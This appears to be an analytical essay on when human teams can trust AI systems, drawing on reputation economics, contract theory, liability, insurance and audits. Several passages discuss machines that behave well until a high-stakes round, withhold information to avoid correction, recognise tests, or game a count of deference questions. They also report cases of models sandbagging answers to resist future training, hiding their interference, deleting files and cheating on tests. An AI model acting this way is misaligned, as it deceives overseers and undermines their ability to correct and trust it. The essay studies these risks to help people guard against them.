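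Dog handlers have help from breeders, who have selected dogs over many generations for working with people, and from trainers, who can reject unsuitable animals. Handlers then spend a long time with their dogs and learn what fear or distraction looks like in each one. The National Academies committee also cites human-animal teams as evidence that partners can work together without a shared mental model. But such a team relies on an animal that changes slowly and whose fears and appetites are partly familiar.

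A machine may change overnight. If its developer replaces the underlying model every few months, it is as if the handler gets a new dog with the old name each time. In the armour example, if an update lowers the machine's weight on health from 0.65 to 0.5, its advice stays the same at buildings where the chance of a threat is 0.3, so even an attentive handler would notice nothing there. The change would appear only at a dangerous building, where the new version no longer recommends armour.

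Wood's answer would be to involve the handler in the retraining. An army that trains its own drones could do this, but it is much less practical for people who work with a general-purpose language model, since they normally see none of the training and may not know what the developer changed.

Wood concedes that new environments will always be difficult for AI systems, and that a good handler knows this and may keep the system on its leash. This helps when the handler recognises that a situation is new, but it helps less when the situation looks ordinary to the handler and differs from the system's training in a way that affects only the machine. A failure can also spread further than it would with a single frightened dog, because a fault in a model that runs on many networked machines can affect all of them.

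Wood also concedes in a footnote that familiarity breeds trust but doesn't by itself make people good at predicting what an animal will do; they also need some technical knowledge. If so, familiarity alone may produce the overtrust that calibration is meant to prevent. Wood presents the approach as a sketch and leaves testing it to later work. For now, it is most convincing for a machine that stays the same, works in the sort of place where its handler saw it trained, and can fail without making others fail.

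### What a contract leaves out

A team that relies on goals and rules has to state them, however well the partners know each other. Lawyers and economists have long tried to do this with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists call the ideal a complete contingent contract. It would align the worker perfectly with the employer by specifying the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but in practice hardly anyone can write one.

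Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every circumstance, and thinking through and writing down even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some things that matter can't be described unambiguously or proved to a court afterwards. Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. For example, "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't mention what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

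Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that reward functions fall short for much the same reasons, and that errors in them are therefore routine and largely unavoidable. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to score highly by going round in circles without ever finishing the race.

Their main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then encounters a vase in its path. The robot gets a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking things, so it ignores the vase. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk round it, because she knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel bad about breaking it. Courts and customs supply the terms that her employer left out. She and her employer both know this, so they can sign a contract that leaves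 so much out.

More rules don't necessarily help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs in which only some parts are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test practice and less of the creative problem-solving that tests miss. A fixed salary can therefore be better, even though it ignores the test scores. Likewise, if a search team sets its machine a precise time target because time is easy to measure, it may get less of the care that it couldn't specify.

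### A robot that follows every rule

An extension of the vase example shows how far rules can stand in for shared values. Suppose a hospital robot has to move 20 boxes out of a storeroom. It is 11:10, and the ward has given the robot four rules: deliver every box by noon, injure nobody, stay on this floor and report anything that breaks.

The short route takes two minutes per box, but someone has left a vase on it that the robot can't lift and will knock over if it passes. The long route takes three minutes per box. The robot needs 40 minutes by the short route and would finish at 11:50. It needs an hour by the long route, so four of the 20 boxes would miss the noon deadline. Only the short route satisfies all the rules, so the robot takes it, breaks the vase, reports the breakage and finishes early.

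The boxes contain old paperwork. Somebody picked noon because it was a round number. The vase was a present from the family of a nurse who died. Everyone on the ward would have preferred four of the boxes to be late.

The robot did well by the measures of Hunt and colleagues. It was capable, and it took the route that anyone who knew its rules would have predicted. It pursued the team's goal without gaining any advantage for itself and broke no principle, so another robot watching would have no reason to lower its estimate of the first robot's integrity. A nurse watching would lower hers, because people also judge by their values, but she could do so only after the vase was broken.

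The ward could add a rule against breaking things. But the next boxes may contain equipment for trauma patients, and the robot would then go the long way round and deliver four boxes late, even though everyone would gladly have sacrificed the vase. An exception for medical emergencies would fix that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then add a case in which the vase is sacred, and the patients who need the equipment believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. That case needs another exception, which is also easy to write, but only after somebody has thought of it.

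To fill the gaps, they want machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions. They don't propose writing the community's values into the machine, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. The machine would not have to feel about vases as the nurses do, only to predict how they feel and give that enough weight.

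A current language model could very likely predict that people on a ward would be upset about the vase, so knowing this is probably the easier part by now. The robot also has to weigh their upset against four late boxes, and whatever determines that weighting is a value in the sense used here. The nurses can't tell from the machine how it weighs the two, just as the soldier couldn't.

### Renegotiating, asking and narrowing the task

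Defenders of goals and rules can point out that people get a great deal done under incomplete contracts, partly by renegotiating them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later. Similarly, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* includes goal negotiation among the abilities a machine needs, especially when the situation changes and the team has to adapt. The robot could report that the deadline and the vase are in conflict, and the ward would move the deadline.

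People and machines can renegotiate agreed terms if there is time to talk and the machine notices that something needs discussion. Renegotiation works better if the machine has no reason to preserve the old terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that if a more capable machine predicts that people will rewrite its reward function, it may withhold information to prevent this. A machine that is uncertain about what people want might instead value their corrections because it can learn more about its real task from them, though this result is mainly theoretical.

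Another way is for the machine to defer to a person whenever the rules don't cover a situation. Someone has to have authority over whatever a contract leaves out, and it seems natural to give that authority to the person. But it is hard to decide when the machine should ask.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the ward would want to save the vase and that it would want the boxes on time. By the ward's own reckoning, wrongly breaking the vase would cost 20 points and wrongly delaying the boxes would cost 10. Going ahead and breaking the vase then has an expected cost of ½ × 20 = 10, and going round has an expected cost of ½ × 10 = 5. If interrupting a nurse costs 2 points and always produces the right answer, the robot should ask. More generally, asking is worthwhile when

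cost of asking < the smaller of q × L and (1 − q) × D,

where q is the chance that the ward would want to save the vase, L is the loss from wrongly breaking it and D is the loss from wrongly delaying the boxes.

Now suppose that the robot's values match the ward's, except that it puts the loss from breaking the vase at 3 points instead of 20. Its expected loss from going ahead is 1.5 points, which is less than it would lose by asking, so it goes ahead without asking and breaks the vase. A machine that defers only on questions it judges important enough is still using its own values to decide when to defer.

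The ward could set the trigger itself, for example by requiring the robot to ask before it touches anything that isn't a box. But fixed triggers tend to be clumsy. Klein, Woods and colleagues say that alarms with rigid thresholds usually go off too early, and therefore too often, or too late. A person who is asked also depends on the machine's description of the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A nurse who is told only that "an obstacle" is delaying the boxes has formal authority but little real authority.

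A machine's willingness to ask people might be a sign that it is well aligned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reason that a badly aligned machine loses more by being overruled than a well aligned one, because being overruled moves it further from what it would have chosen. But a count of questions would be easy to exploit, since a machine could ask often about matters on which it already agrees with people and not ask about the rest. A useful test would have to look at which questions it asks.

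The remaining option is to give the machine less to decide. Klein and colleagues mention that some human teams, knowing they can't manage complex interactions, simplify their plans. The hospital could likewise mark a lane on the floor, keep the robot in it and have the robot stop whenever anything is in the way.

Narrowing the task in this way makes the robot less useful, and the more a team needs a machine for its judgement, the more it loses. The trade-off between obstacles and deadlines also remains, because a robot that always stops in effect ranks any obstacle above any deadline. But people on the ward chose that ranking and can see it from the lane markings. Someone who must get equipment to a trauma patient by noon knows that the robot may stop for a vase, and can send a porter instead.

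## When does a good record justify more trust?

A hospital that keeps its robot in a marked lane will probably want to let it out eventually. People usually give a new colleague more responsibility if the first few months go well. They could do the same with a machine, since they can record what it does without seeing its inner workings. But a record consists of conduct, and different values can produce the same conduct. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how much people can still learn from a record about partners whose motives are uncertain, mostly sellers, borrowers and advisers.

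### Incentive and evidence

*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) distinguishes two mechanisms that are both called reputation. Repeated dealing gives a partner a reason to behave well, because bad behaviour now would lose it business later. Repeated dealing also gives evidence about what kind of partner it is.

The incentive works even on a partner that everyone knows to be selfish. Suppose a seller can spend an amount e to make a product that works. Buyers will pay 1 for such a product but can't check it before they pay. In a single sale, the seller does best to save the money and hand over a dud. If buyers never return after a dud, though, honest selling earns 1 − e in every period, while cheating earns 1 once. With γ again as the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, honesty pays if

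(1 − e) / (1 − γ) ≥ 1, that is, if γ ≥ e.

A seller whose effort costs 0.4 stays honest as long as income in the next period is worth at least 40% as much to it as income now. Buyers don't need to know anything about the seller's values except that it wants their future business.

However, honesty has to be the better choice even when temptation is greatest, not just on average. In Cabral's model of lending, a borrower can either repay and keep the profit from an investment, or run off with a loan of 1. If the profit is always 0.5, the borrower repays when γ is at least 0.5. If the profit varies randomly between 0.3 and 0.7, its average is still 0.5, but γ has to be at least 0.58 for the borrower to always repay, because running off is more tempting when the profit is low.

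In Cabral's simplest version of the evidence mechanism, good sellers' products work more often than bad sellers' products, and neither kind of seller can change this. Buyers who count successes and failures will eventually learn which kind of seller they have. This conclusion depends on the bad seller behaving the same way in every round.

### An opponent who acts like a friend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. The theory explains why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and when a partner benefits from exploiting its reputation.

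In this kind of model, a friendly adviser always tells the truth. According to *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth too, to build a reputation, and sometimes lies to exploit it.

An adviser that is really an opponent has to compare what it would gain by lying now with what it would lose afterwards. If it expects ten more rounds worth 2 points each, it has 20 points to lose, so it will pass up a lie worth 5 points but not one worth 50. An opponent may therefore help with any number of small decisions, building the same record a friend would, and then lie to its partner about a large one.

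Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a case in which a board fills a post with one of two candidates in each of five rounds. The dull candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. The able one is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the other. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate really prefers its policy, so it would choose the dull one if there were only one round.

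Over five rounds, the board starts with the able candidate. He wants to keep the post, so he follows the board's policy in the first three rounds whichever policy he prefers. The board therefore learns nothing from these rounds, and its estimate that he shares its preferences stays at one in three. In the fourth round, a candidate who prefers the other policy follows it half the time. If he follows the board's policy in that round, the board's estimate rises to a half. In the last round, a candidate who prefers the other policy always follows it.

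The board can expect about 4.2 points in total from the able candidate, compared with 2.5 from the dull one. It gains by relying on the able candidate for three rounds, even though those rounds give it no reason to trust him more. Because every round counts equally, the board has already collected most of the benefit by the time he might turn against it. If nearly everything depended on the last round, the gains from three good rounds would make up for little of the loss if he turned then.

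An opponent can betray trust more than once if honest advisers also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as financial insiders. An opportunist can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because the public can't be sure that a wrong forecast was dishonest. Similarly, the soldier in the armour example can't be sure whether the machine's bad advice was dishonest or the result of faulty sensors.

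### An illustration: twenty faultless rounds

In this invented example, a team puts the chance that a machine's values match the team's at 0.9 before working with it. The machine then completes 20 rounds without a fault. In the next round, which is much more important, relying on the machine gains 10 points if the values match and loses 100 if they don't, while doing the work by hand gains nothing.

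Suppose first that a mismatched machine would have shown itself in 10% of rounds. It would then have had a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of getting through all 20 unnoticed. The rule for updating beliefs that Cabral applies to sellers gives the chance of a match as

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) ≈ 0.987.

Suppose instead that a mismatched machine would behave well until a high-stakes round. It would be certain to pass the first 20 rounds, so 0.12 in the formula becomes 1 and the result is 0.9, the same as the team's starting estimate.

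| How a mismatched machine behaves | Chance of a match after 20 faultless rounds | Expected value of relying on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| shows itself in 10% of rounds | 0.987 | about +8.5 |
| behaves well until a high-stakes round | 0.9 | −1 |

The record is the same in both cases, but relying on the machine is worthwhile only in the first. The team breaks even when the chance of a match is 100/110, or about 0.909. One faultless round is enough to reach that figure in the first case, but even a million would not be enough in the second.

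A team can't tell which case it is in by counting successes alone. It also needs some idea of what a machine with mismatched values would have done in the same rounds, and the record doesn't show that.

### Raising the stakes step by step

One response is to raise the stakes gradually instead of jumping from trivial rounds to a vital one. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models two partners who are unsure of each other, jointly set the stakes, and can each cooperate or betray the other at any time. Betrayal ends the relationship. Some partners prefer to betray, while others prefer to cooperate as long as their partner does. If the stakes start small and grow, two partners of the second kind can cooperate forever, and a partner who is betrayed early loses little.

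In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson finds that when partners can commit to a schedule for raising the stakes, treacherous ones reveal themselves quickly under the best schedules, and cooperative ones can succeed however pessimistic they are at first. Treacherous partners reveal themselves more slowly if the partners can renegotiate the stakes along the way. A hospital that wants to learn from a gradual roll-out may therefore do well to fix the steps in advance, so that it isn't tempted to skip some after a run of good weeks.

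Starting small doesn't suit every partnership. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study two partners, one who has information and one who uses it to make decisions. The second may secretly want each decision to differ by some amount from what the first would choose. A machine that acts on what a person tells it would be the second partner. If it ever follows its bias, the person finds out and stops telling it anything useful.

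By holding back for one more round, the biased partner loses b² times the current stakes but gains another round of good information, worth a quarter of the next round's stakes. In the arrangement that Atakan and colleagues find best for the informed partner, this loss and gain are equal in every round before the last, so each round's stakes are 4b² times those of the round before. Stakes therefore grow if b is above one half and shrink if it is below. When the possible conflict is slight, the informed partner does better to begin with the important decisions, although that arrangement is not the best for the other partner.

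One of their examples has ten rounds, a bias of 1 and a 90% chance that the deciding partner is biased. During the first six rounds, a biased partner behaves perfectly, so nobody learns whether the partner is biased. After that, a biased partner follows its bias some of the time, so each further clean round is evidence that the partner is unbiased. By the last round, a partner with a clean record has a 50% chance of being unbiased, up from 10%. Their formulas imply that eight out of nine biased partners expose themselves before then, while less is at stake. But the last round carries three quarters of the total stakes, and a biased partner that gets that far always follows its bias, so there is still a 50% chance that the largest decision will be biased.

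Gradual steps may work better with a machine that has different priorities but isn't trying to hide them. In the armour example, a soldier who goes straight from buildings with a 0.3 chance of a threat to one with a 0.7 chance loses 1.9 points by following the machine's advice. If the soldier moves up gradually, the first clear disagreement might come at 0.5, where following the advice would lose only half a point more than ignoring it. The soldier couldn't be sure the disagreement was about priorities without knowing the threat, but would have an early reason to ask.

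### When a well-matched partner protects its reputation

A record can also distort the advice of a partner who wants exactly what its user wants. Morris gives the example of an investor whose financial adviser may be honest or may be trying to get rid of surplus stock. A dishonest adviser recommends buying more often than an honest one, so advising the investor to buy lowers the adviser's reputation and advising against it raises it, whether or not the advice turns out to be correct.

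An honest adviser who hopes the investor will still listen next year then has a reason to warn against a good investment today. If she cares enough about her future influence, her advice conveys no information. In Morris's model, she wants influence only because she has useful things to tell the investor later.

A soldier who suspects machines of recklessness could put a well-matched machine under the same pressure. To look careful, it might recommend armour at safe buildings, which would slow the search without preventing many injuries. In the model, watching an adviser's record still restrains biased advisers and helps to identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the distortion, depending on the case.

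### Does the machine have a future to lose?

These models assume that a partner cares about future dealings. People who cheat a colleague usually have to face that colleague again, and may lose their job. A language model that handles one conversation and keeps no memory of it may have nothing comparable at stake. If it gives no weight to the future, γ is zero in Cabral's condition, and threatening to take away its work has no effect.

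Reputation could fail as an incentive for a machine that gives no weight to later rounds, but the same indifference would make its record better evidence. Such a machine has no reason to fake good behaviour in the current round, so its small decisions are a fairer sample of how it decides.

The dangerous case is a machine that cares about some later outcome and can tell which rounds affect it. The machine doesn't have to value its own reputation or survival. If it can bring about the outcome only while people rely on it, it has the same reason to wait as the opponent in Sobel's theory. Some current models seem to respond to what will happen after a conversation ends. In Anthropic's experiment with AI judges, Claude models gave far more wrong answers when the correct answer would have been used to train refusals out of future models. This suggests that at least some models don't ignore the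 future, though it isn't evidence that they wait patiently. Some models can also apparently recognise a test, which is closely related to telling a trivial round from an important one.

The company that makes the machine loses future business if customers leave, so it has a reason to fix the faults they complain about. That incentive is much weaker for a trade-off between safety and speed that customers never notice.

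### Updates, copies and new names

A human colleague stays much the same person over ten years, but an update can change a machine. In Cabral's lecture notes, a partner's type can change from one period to the next, and an old record then counts for less. Suppose that the chance of a match in the illustration has reached 0.987 when the developer updates the machine, and that the update has a 10% chance of turning a matched machine into a mismatched one. (The chance that it repairs a mismatched one is too small to make much difference here.) The chance of a match falls to about 0.89, and the important round again has a negative expected value. Any chance of such a change above about 8% would make the expected value negative.

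If mismatched machines reveal the mismatch in 10% of rounds, three faultless rounds after the update would make reliance worthwhile again. So a team could treat an updated machine as partly new and go back to relying on it only for small decisions for a short time. But the team has to know that an update has happened, and users of an online service may not.

A team can learn about its machine from rounds completed by other copies of it. Suppose that a mismatch in values causes a visible fault only once in a thousand rounds. Twenty faultless rounds then raise the chance of a match only from 0.9 to 0.902. But if a thousand copies have each completed 20 faultless rounds, the combined record of 20,000 rounds, more than any human colleague could bring to a new job, almost rules out such a mismatch.

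The combined record is only this good if people report failures and share the reports. Cabral describes borrowers in large developing countries who can default on one lender and go to another, because lenders can't easily communicate. Hospitals that don't share their robots' mistakes would leave one another in the same position as those lenders. Copies may also behave differently under different instructions or alongside different teammates. And a record is only faultless by the standards of whoever kept it, so a cautious soldier can learn very little from the satisfaction of a thousand users who prefer speed.

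When copies of a machine share a record, they also share its gaps. If the machine would behave well only until the stakes are high, 20,000 low-stakes rounds are no more informative than 20 about what it will do then, and many copies may fail at once.

A bad record can disappear if its owner can easily change names. Cabral models a market in which sellers last for two periods and take a new name after a failure. Suppose half of all sellers are good, and good ones succeed 90% of the time and bad ones 50%. Bad sellers change names more often, so only about 42% of the sellers with new names are good. A buyer should therefore trust an unfamiliar name less than the average seller. The same reasoning would apply to AI products if developers withdrew products with poor records and re-released them under new names. In Cabral's lending model, newcomers have to begin with small loans, which discourages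 people from abandoning an old identity.

### Teams that last an afternoon

Some teams have no time to build a record. Debra Meyerson and colleagues introduced the idea of swift trust in 1996 to explain how temporary groups of strangers work together. Members act from the start as if they trusted one another, then check and adjust as they go. They judge one another by category, using roles and sometimes surface cues such as tone of voice or dress.

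In the illustration, the initial 0.9 comes from the category. A new machine has no record to raise that figure, so the team should rely on it for some decisions and not for others. A decision that gains 1 point if values match and loses 5 if they don't has an expected value of +0.4, but the important round, with its possible loss of 100, still has an expected value of −1. Short-lived teams therefore follow the same logic as lasting ones, except that when they should rely on a machine depends almost entirely on where the starting figure comes from.

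Knowing that someone is an anaesthetist helps colleagues judge how far to trust them, because anaesthetists are selected and trained. An anaesthetist also has a reputation to protect, since they will work with other colleagues after the team breaks up. A machine can have something similar if the same version has a long public record elsewhere. Surface cues are much less useful, since a language model can adopt a calm professional tone whatever its priorities are.

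Swift trust is also fragile, and critics have called it a way of managing risk rather than a form of trust. It depends on members checking one another, but people tend to look for evidence that confirms their first impression of a teammate and can overlook evidence against it. A team may remember 20 faultless rounds when it looked closely at only 18 of them.

### How much mismatch would stay hidden?

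Machines that hide the wrong priorities and wait for a chance to act on them may be rare. Most machines with the wrong priorities probably acquired them by accident and don't try to hide them. Agents that delete a colleague's file to finish a task, or cheat in half of their test runs, aren't trying to build a good reputation. If this is the usual kind of mismatch, people can learn much more from records than the worst case suggests.

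The illustration partly supports this. Suppose that half of all mismatched machines would behave faultlessly until the important round, and the other half would reveal the mismatch in 10% of rounds. After 20 faultless rounds, the chance of a match is about 0.94, and relying on the machine is worth about 3.5 points. Relying on it remains worthwhile until the share of mismatched machines that would wait reaches about 89%. A team can therefore believe that many mismatched machines would wait and still learn enough from a faultless record to justify relying on the machine.

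But a mismatch can stay hidden even when the machine isn't trying to hide it. The machine in the armour example conceals nothing, yet we learn as little about it from a hundred safe buildings as we would if it were behaving well only until it had a chance to do otherwise. How much trust a good record justifies therefore depends on the share of mismatched machines that would have looked faultless in the rounds so far, for whatever reason. Nobody has measured this share for any machine in use.

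A team can reduce that share by choosing its rounds well. Rounds in 20 buildings with different levels of threat, including some staged ones where nobody can get hurt, would expose an openly reckless machine that could go unnoticed in 20 safe buildings. Staging is less useful against a machine that recognises it. The variety of a record may therefore matter more than its length, particularly if most mismatch is accidental.

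The share of mismatched machines that a record cannot expose limits how much trust the record can justify. If half of all mismatched machines would look faultless until the important round, the chance of a match can never rise above about 0.947, however long the record gets. That is enough when the possible loss is 100 points. If the loss were 1,000, the team would need a chance of at least 0.99, which no record could provide unless the hidden share were below 9%. With a larger hidden share, the team would do better to look for a way to reduce the loss.

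## Can limits on harm, liability and certification reduce the trust that is needed?

A team that can't become surer of its machine can try to make the machine's failures cheaper. Suppose that handing over a task gains G points, compared with doing it by hand, if the machine acts as the team wants, and loses L points if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it acts as wanted, delegating gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero when

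p > L / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 90, the team should delegate only if p is above 0.9. If something caps the loss at 10, the threshold falls to 0.5, and a team with serious doubts about its machine can still use it.

A cap on harm helps whether a machine does damage because it has different priorities, because it misread a label or because someone hijacked it, and the team doesn't need to know which. A cap may also make betrayal less likely, though good behavior under a cap is weak evidence that the machine would behave well without it.

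### What limits cost the team

Suppose a ward lets an AI agent order its supplies for a month. Without limits, the gain is 10 and the loss is 90, as above. The ward could restrict the agent in several ways, and the figures for each are invented.

A monthly spending limit caps the loss at 10. Staff then have to place the large orders themselves, so the gain falls to 4.

Alternatively, suppliers could hold every order for a day so that staff can cancel it. The ward always loses 1 point from the delay, another 2 if staff cancel the bad orders, and the full 90 if nobody notices them in time.

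A nurse could also approve orders before they go out. Suppose she catches 80% of the potential damage in the orders she checks. Checking every order takes time worth 5 points. Checking only the five largest, which account for 80 of the 90 points at risk, takes time worth half a point.

| Arrangement | Gain if the agent acts as wanted | Average loss if it doesn't | Chance of good conduct needed |
|---|---|---|---|
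| No limits | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Spending limit | 4 | 10 | 0.71 |
| One-day hold, staff notice 90% of the time | 9 | 11.8 | 0.57 |
| One-day hold, staff notice 50% of the time | 9 | 47 | 0.84 |
| Nurse approves every order | 5 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Nurse approves the five largest orders | 9.5 | 26.5 | 0.74 |

Every arrangement lowers the threshold, but if the agent would have behaved perfectly anyway, the ward would be better off without it. The ward should keep ordering by hand if it puts p below 0.71, use the agent with a spending limit if it puts p between 0.71 and about 0.93, and let the agent order everything if it puts p higher than that.

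The limit also has to apply to the total. If it applied to each order separately, an agent could place fifty orders just under it.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss tools of this kind, which work from outside the agent. They compare these tools to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without changing the drivers. One of the tools is the rollback, which voids or undoes what an agent has done, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. But other businesses may resist rollbacks, because a shop would have trouble predicting demand if it couldn't tell which orders would stand. Rollbacks also can't undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot.

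The two one-day rows show how much a rollback depends on someone noticing the mistake. An agent that hides its mistakes, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid its interference in Anthropic's simulated laboratory, can leave a ward with the worse of the two outcomes. A spending limit enforced by the payment system works even when no one is watching. Chan and colleagues also warn that rollbacks may lead developers and users to supervise agents less if someone else bears the cost of undoing the damage.

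Approval has a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that people may ignore requests that come too often or are too complicated. A nurse who checks every order will therefore probably prevent a smaller share of the damage than one who checks only five. Asking her only about steps that could do serious damage saves her time and attention, if the ward can tell in advance which steps those are. Chan and colleagues also doubt that companies will offer enough of these controls. A company that earns money from an agent's purchases has little reason to help users restrict those purchases.

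### Making companies pay

When limits fail, the ward can't recover its losses from the machine, which owns nothing, but it may be able to recover them from a company. The usual argument for making companies pay comes from the theory of principal and agent. Economists use it when one party, the principal, depends on the effort of another, the agent, and can't observe that effort directly. Here the agent is the developer. The principal ties something the agent already wants, usually money, to results the principal can see, and doesn't try to change what the agent cares about.

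Suppose that a developer can spend 4 points on extra testing, which cuts the chance of a 90-point harm from 10% to 2%. The testing prevents 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 points of harm on average, so it is worth doing. A developer that bears none of the harm will still skip it. If the developer has to pay D points in damages, and a victim succeeds in claiming them with probability q, testing pays for the developer when

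0.08 × q × D > 4.

If every victim succeeds, any D above 50 is enough, and full compensation would be 90. The developer then does what someone who cared about the ward would do, even if it cares only about money. If half of victims succeed, D has to be above 100, which is more than the harm. If one in ten succeeds, D has to be above 500, and a small developer might go bankrupt before paying that much.

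So liability can align a company's conduct without aligning its values, as long as victims usually notice the harm and can prove who caused it. Paying damages doesn't affect the machine itself, so the machine's conduct changes only if the developer responds by changing its training or restricting what it can do. Liability gives the developer more reason to investigate the machine's priorities but no better way to do it, so the developer faces much the same difficulty as the ward, which can't read them either.

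A company may also find it cheaper to pass on losses than to prevent them. JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Terms like these put the financial pressure on clients, who usually know much less about the agent than the company that supplies it.

European law is about to limit this for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises a directive adopted in 2024, which covers damage to natural persons from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems among the software it covers. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for lost money. A patient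 injured by a hospital robot could therefore claim under these rules, but a ward could not claim for money its agent wasted.

A claim also requires a defective product. A robot that drives into a patient is probably defective, but it would be much harder to call a robot defective for trading slightly more safety for speed than a particular ward would like.

The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament discuss the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Recent incidents have also raised the question of who should be responsible for harm a model causes during testing, before it is sold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree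 about bringing AI liability rules back.

### Borrowing an insurer's judgement

Insurance caps what the ward can lose, but the insurer has to cover the rest. Suppose the ward puts p at 0.8, so that delegating without limits loses 10 points on average. An insurer offers to pay everything above the first 10 points of loss. If the insurer also puts p at 0.8, it has to charge at least 0.2 × 80 = 16 points to break even, which is more than the ward could gain from the agent. Insurance therefore doesn't make delegation worthwhile when the insurer has the same doubts as the ward.

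If the insurer puts p at 0.95, it can charge as little as 0.05 × 80 = 4 points. The ward expects the agent to bring in 8 points on average. Subtracting 2 for uninsured losses and 4 for the premium leaves a gain of 2 from delegating. The ward can delegate despite its doubts because the insurer is more confident in the agent and has staked money on that judgment.

This is useful if the insurer knows more than the ward, which it might, because it can collect claims from many customers. Chan and colleagues suggest that records of how often human overseers reject an agent's actions could help insurers estimate its reliability. They also suggest using premiums and deductibles (the part of a loss the customer still pays) to counter the carelessness that easy rollbacks may cause.

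An insurer needs larger reserves when the wards it covers all use copies of one model. Suppose it insures 1,000 wards, each with a 5% chance of an 80-point claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 50 claims and will very rarely see more than 75, so 6,000 points in reserve are almost always enough. If all the wards use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still 50 claims, but the insurer may go for years without one and then need 80,000 points to pay 1,000 together. A ward that relies on its policy is therefore also trusting the insurer to have prepared for simultaneous failures.

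### Auditors and certificates

The ward could also rely on someone who has inspected the developer. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside audits by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

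The companies accepted deadlines in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each must form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House statement is less firm about the board committee, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so at the start of 2027 a hospital may be able to find out that a developer has an auditor but not what the auditor thinks.

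Vague promises are a known weakness of such arrangements. Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined earlier pledges and made recommendations about underspecified commitments and public transparency. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the new accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements.

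Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They cite evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate. This can happen when certificates are easy to get, because the least trustworthy sites have the most to gain from one. Suppose that half of all sites are trustworthy, and that 30% of the trustworthy sites and 60% of the others buy a certificate. Only a third of the certified sites are then trustworthy, so a visitor would do better to pick a site at random than to pick a certified one.

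Even an honest certifier can only vouch for what it can find out. Chan and colleagues suggest certifying such things as which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy its user has authorised, and how it handles sensitive information. They think it may be difficult to give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. In the delegation rule, a certifier can therefore assess L more reliably than p. It can test whether an agent can spend more than a set sum, but it has no reliable way to test whether the agent would spend the money as the ward would. Certificates also go out of date, because an update can change the agent.

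### Tracing an action to someone

Liability and insurance both require someone to establish which agent did the damage and who answers for it. One way to do this is what Chan and colleagues call identity binding. The identity of a person or company is confirmed, then linked to an agent or its actions, much as number plates and registries link cars to drivers. The identity needn't be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

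They also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent. If an agent splits a harmful job among several helper agents, an investigator could use the helpers' IDs to trace the job back to the original agent. Ordinary login tokens can't do this, because each works for only one service. An ID could also carry the agent's certificates, so a supplier could check them before accepting an order.

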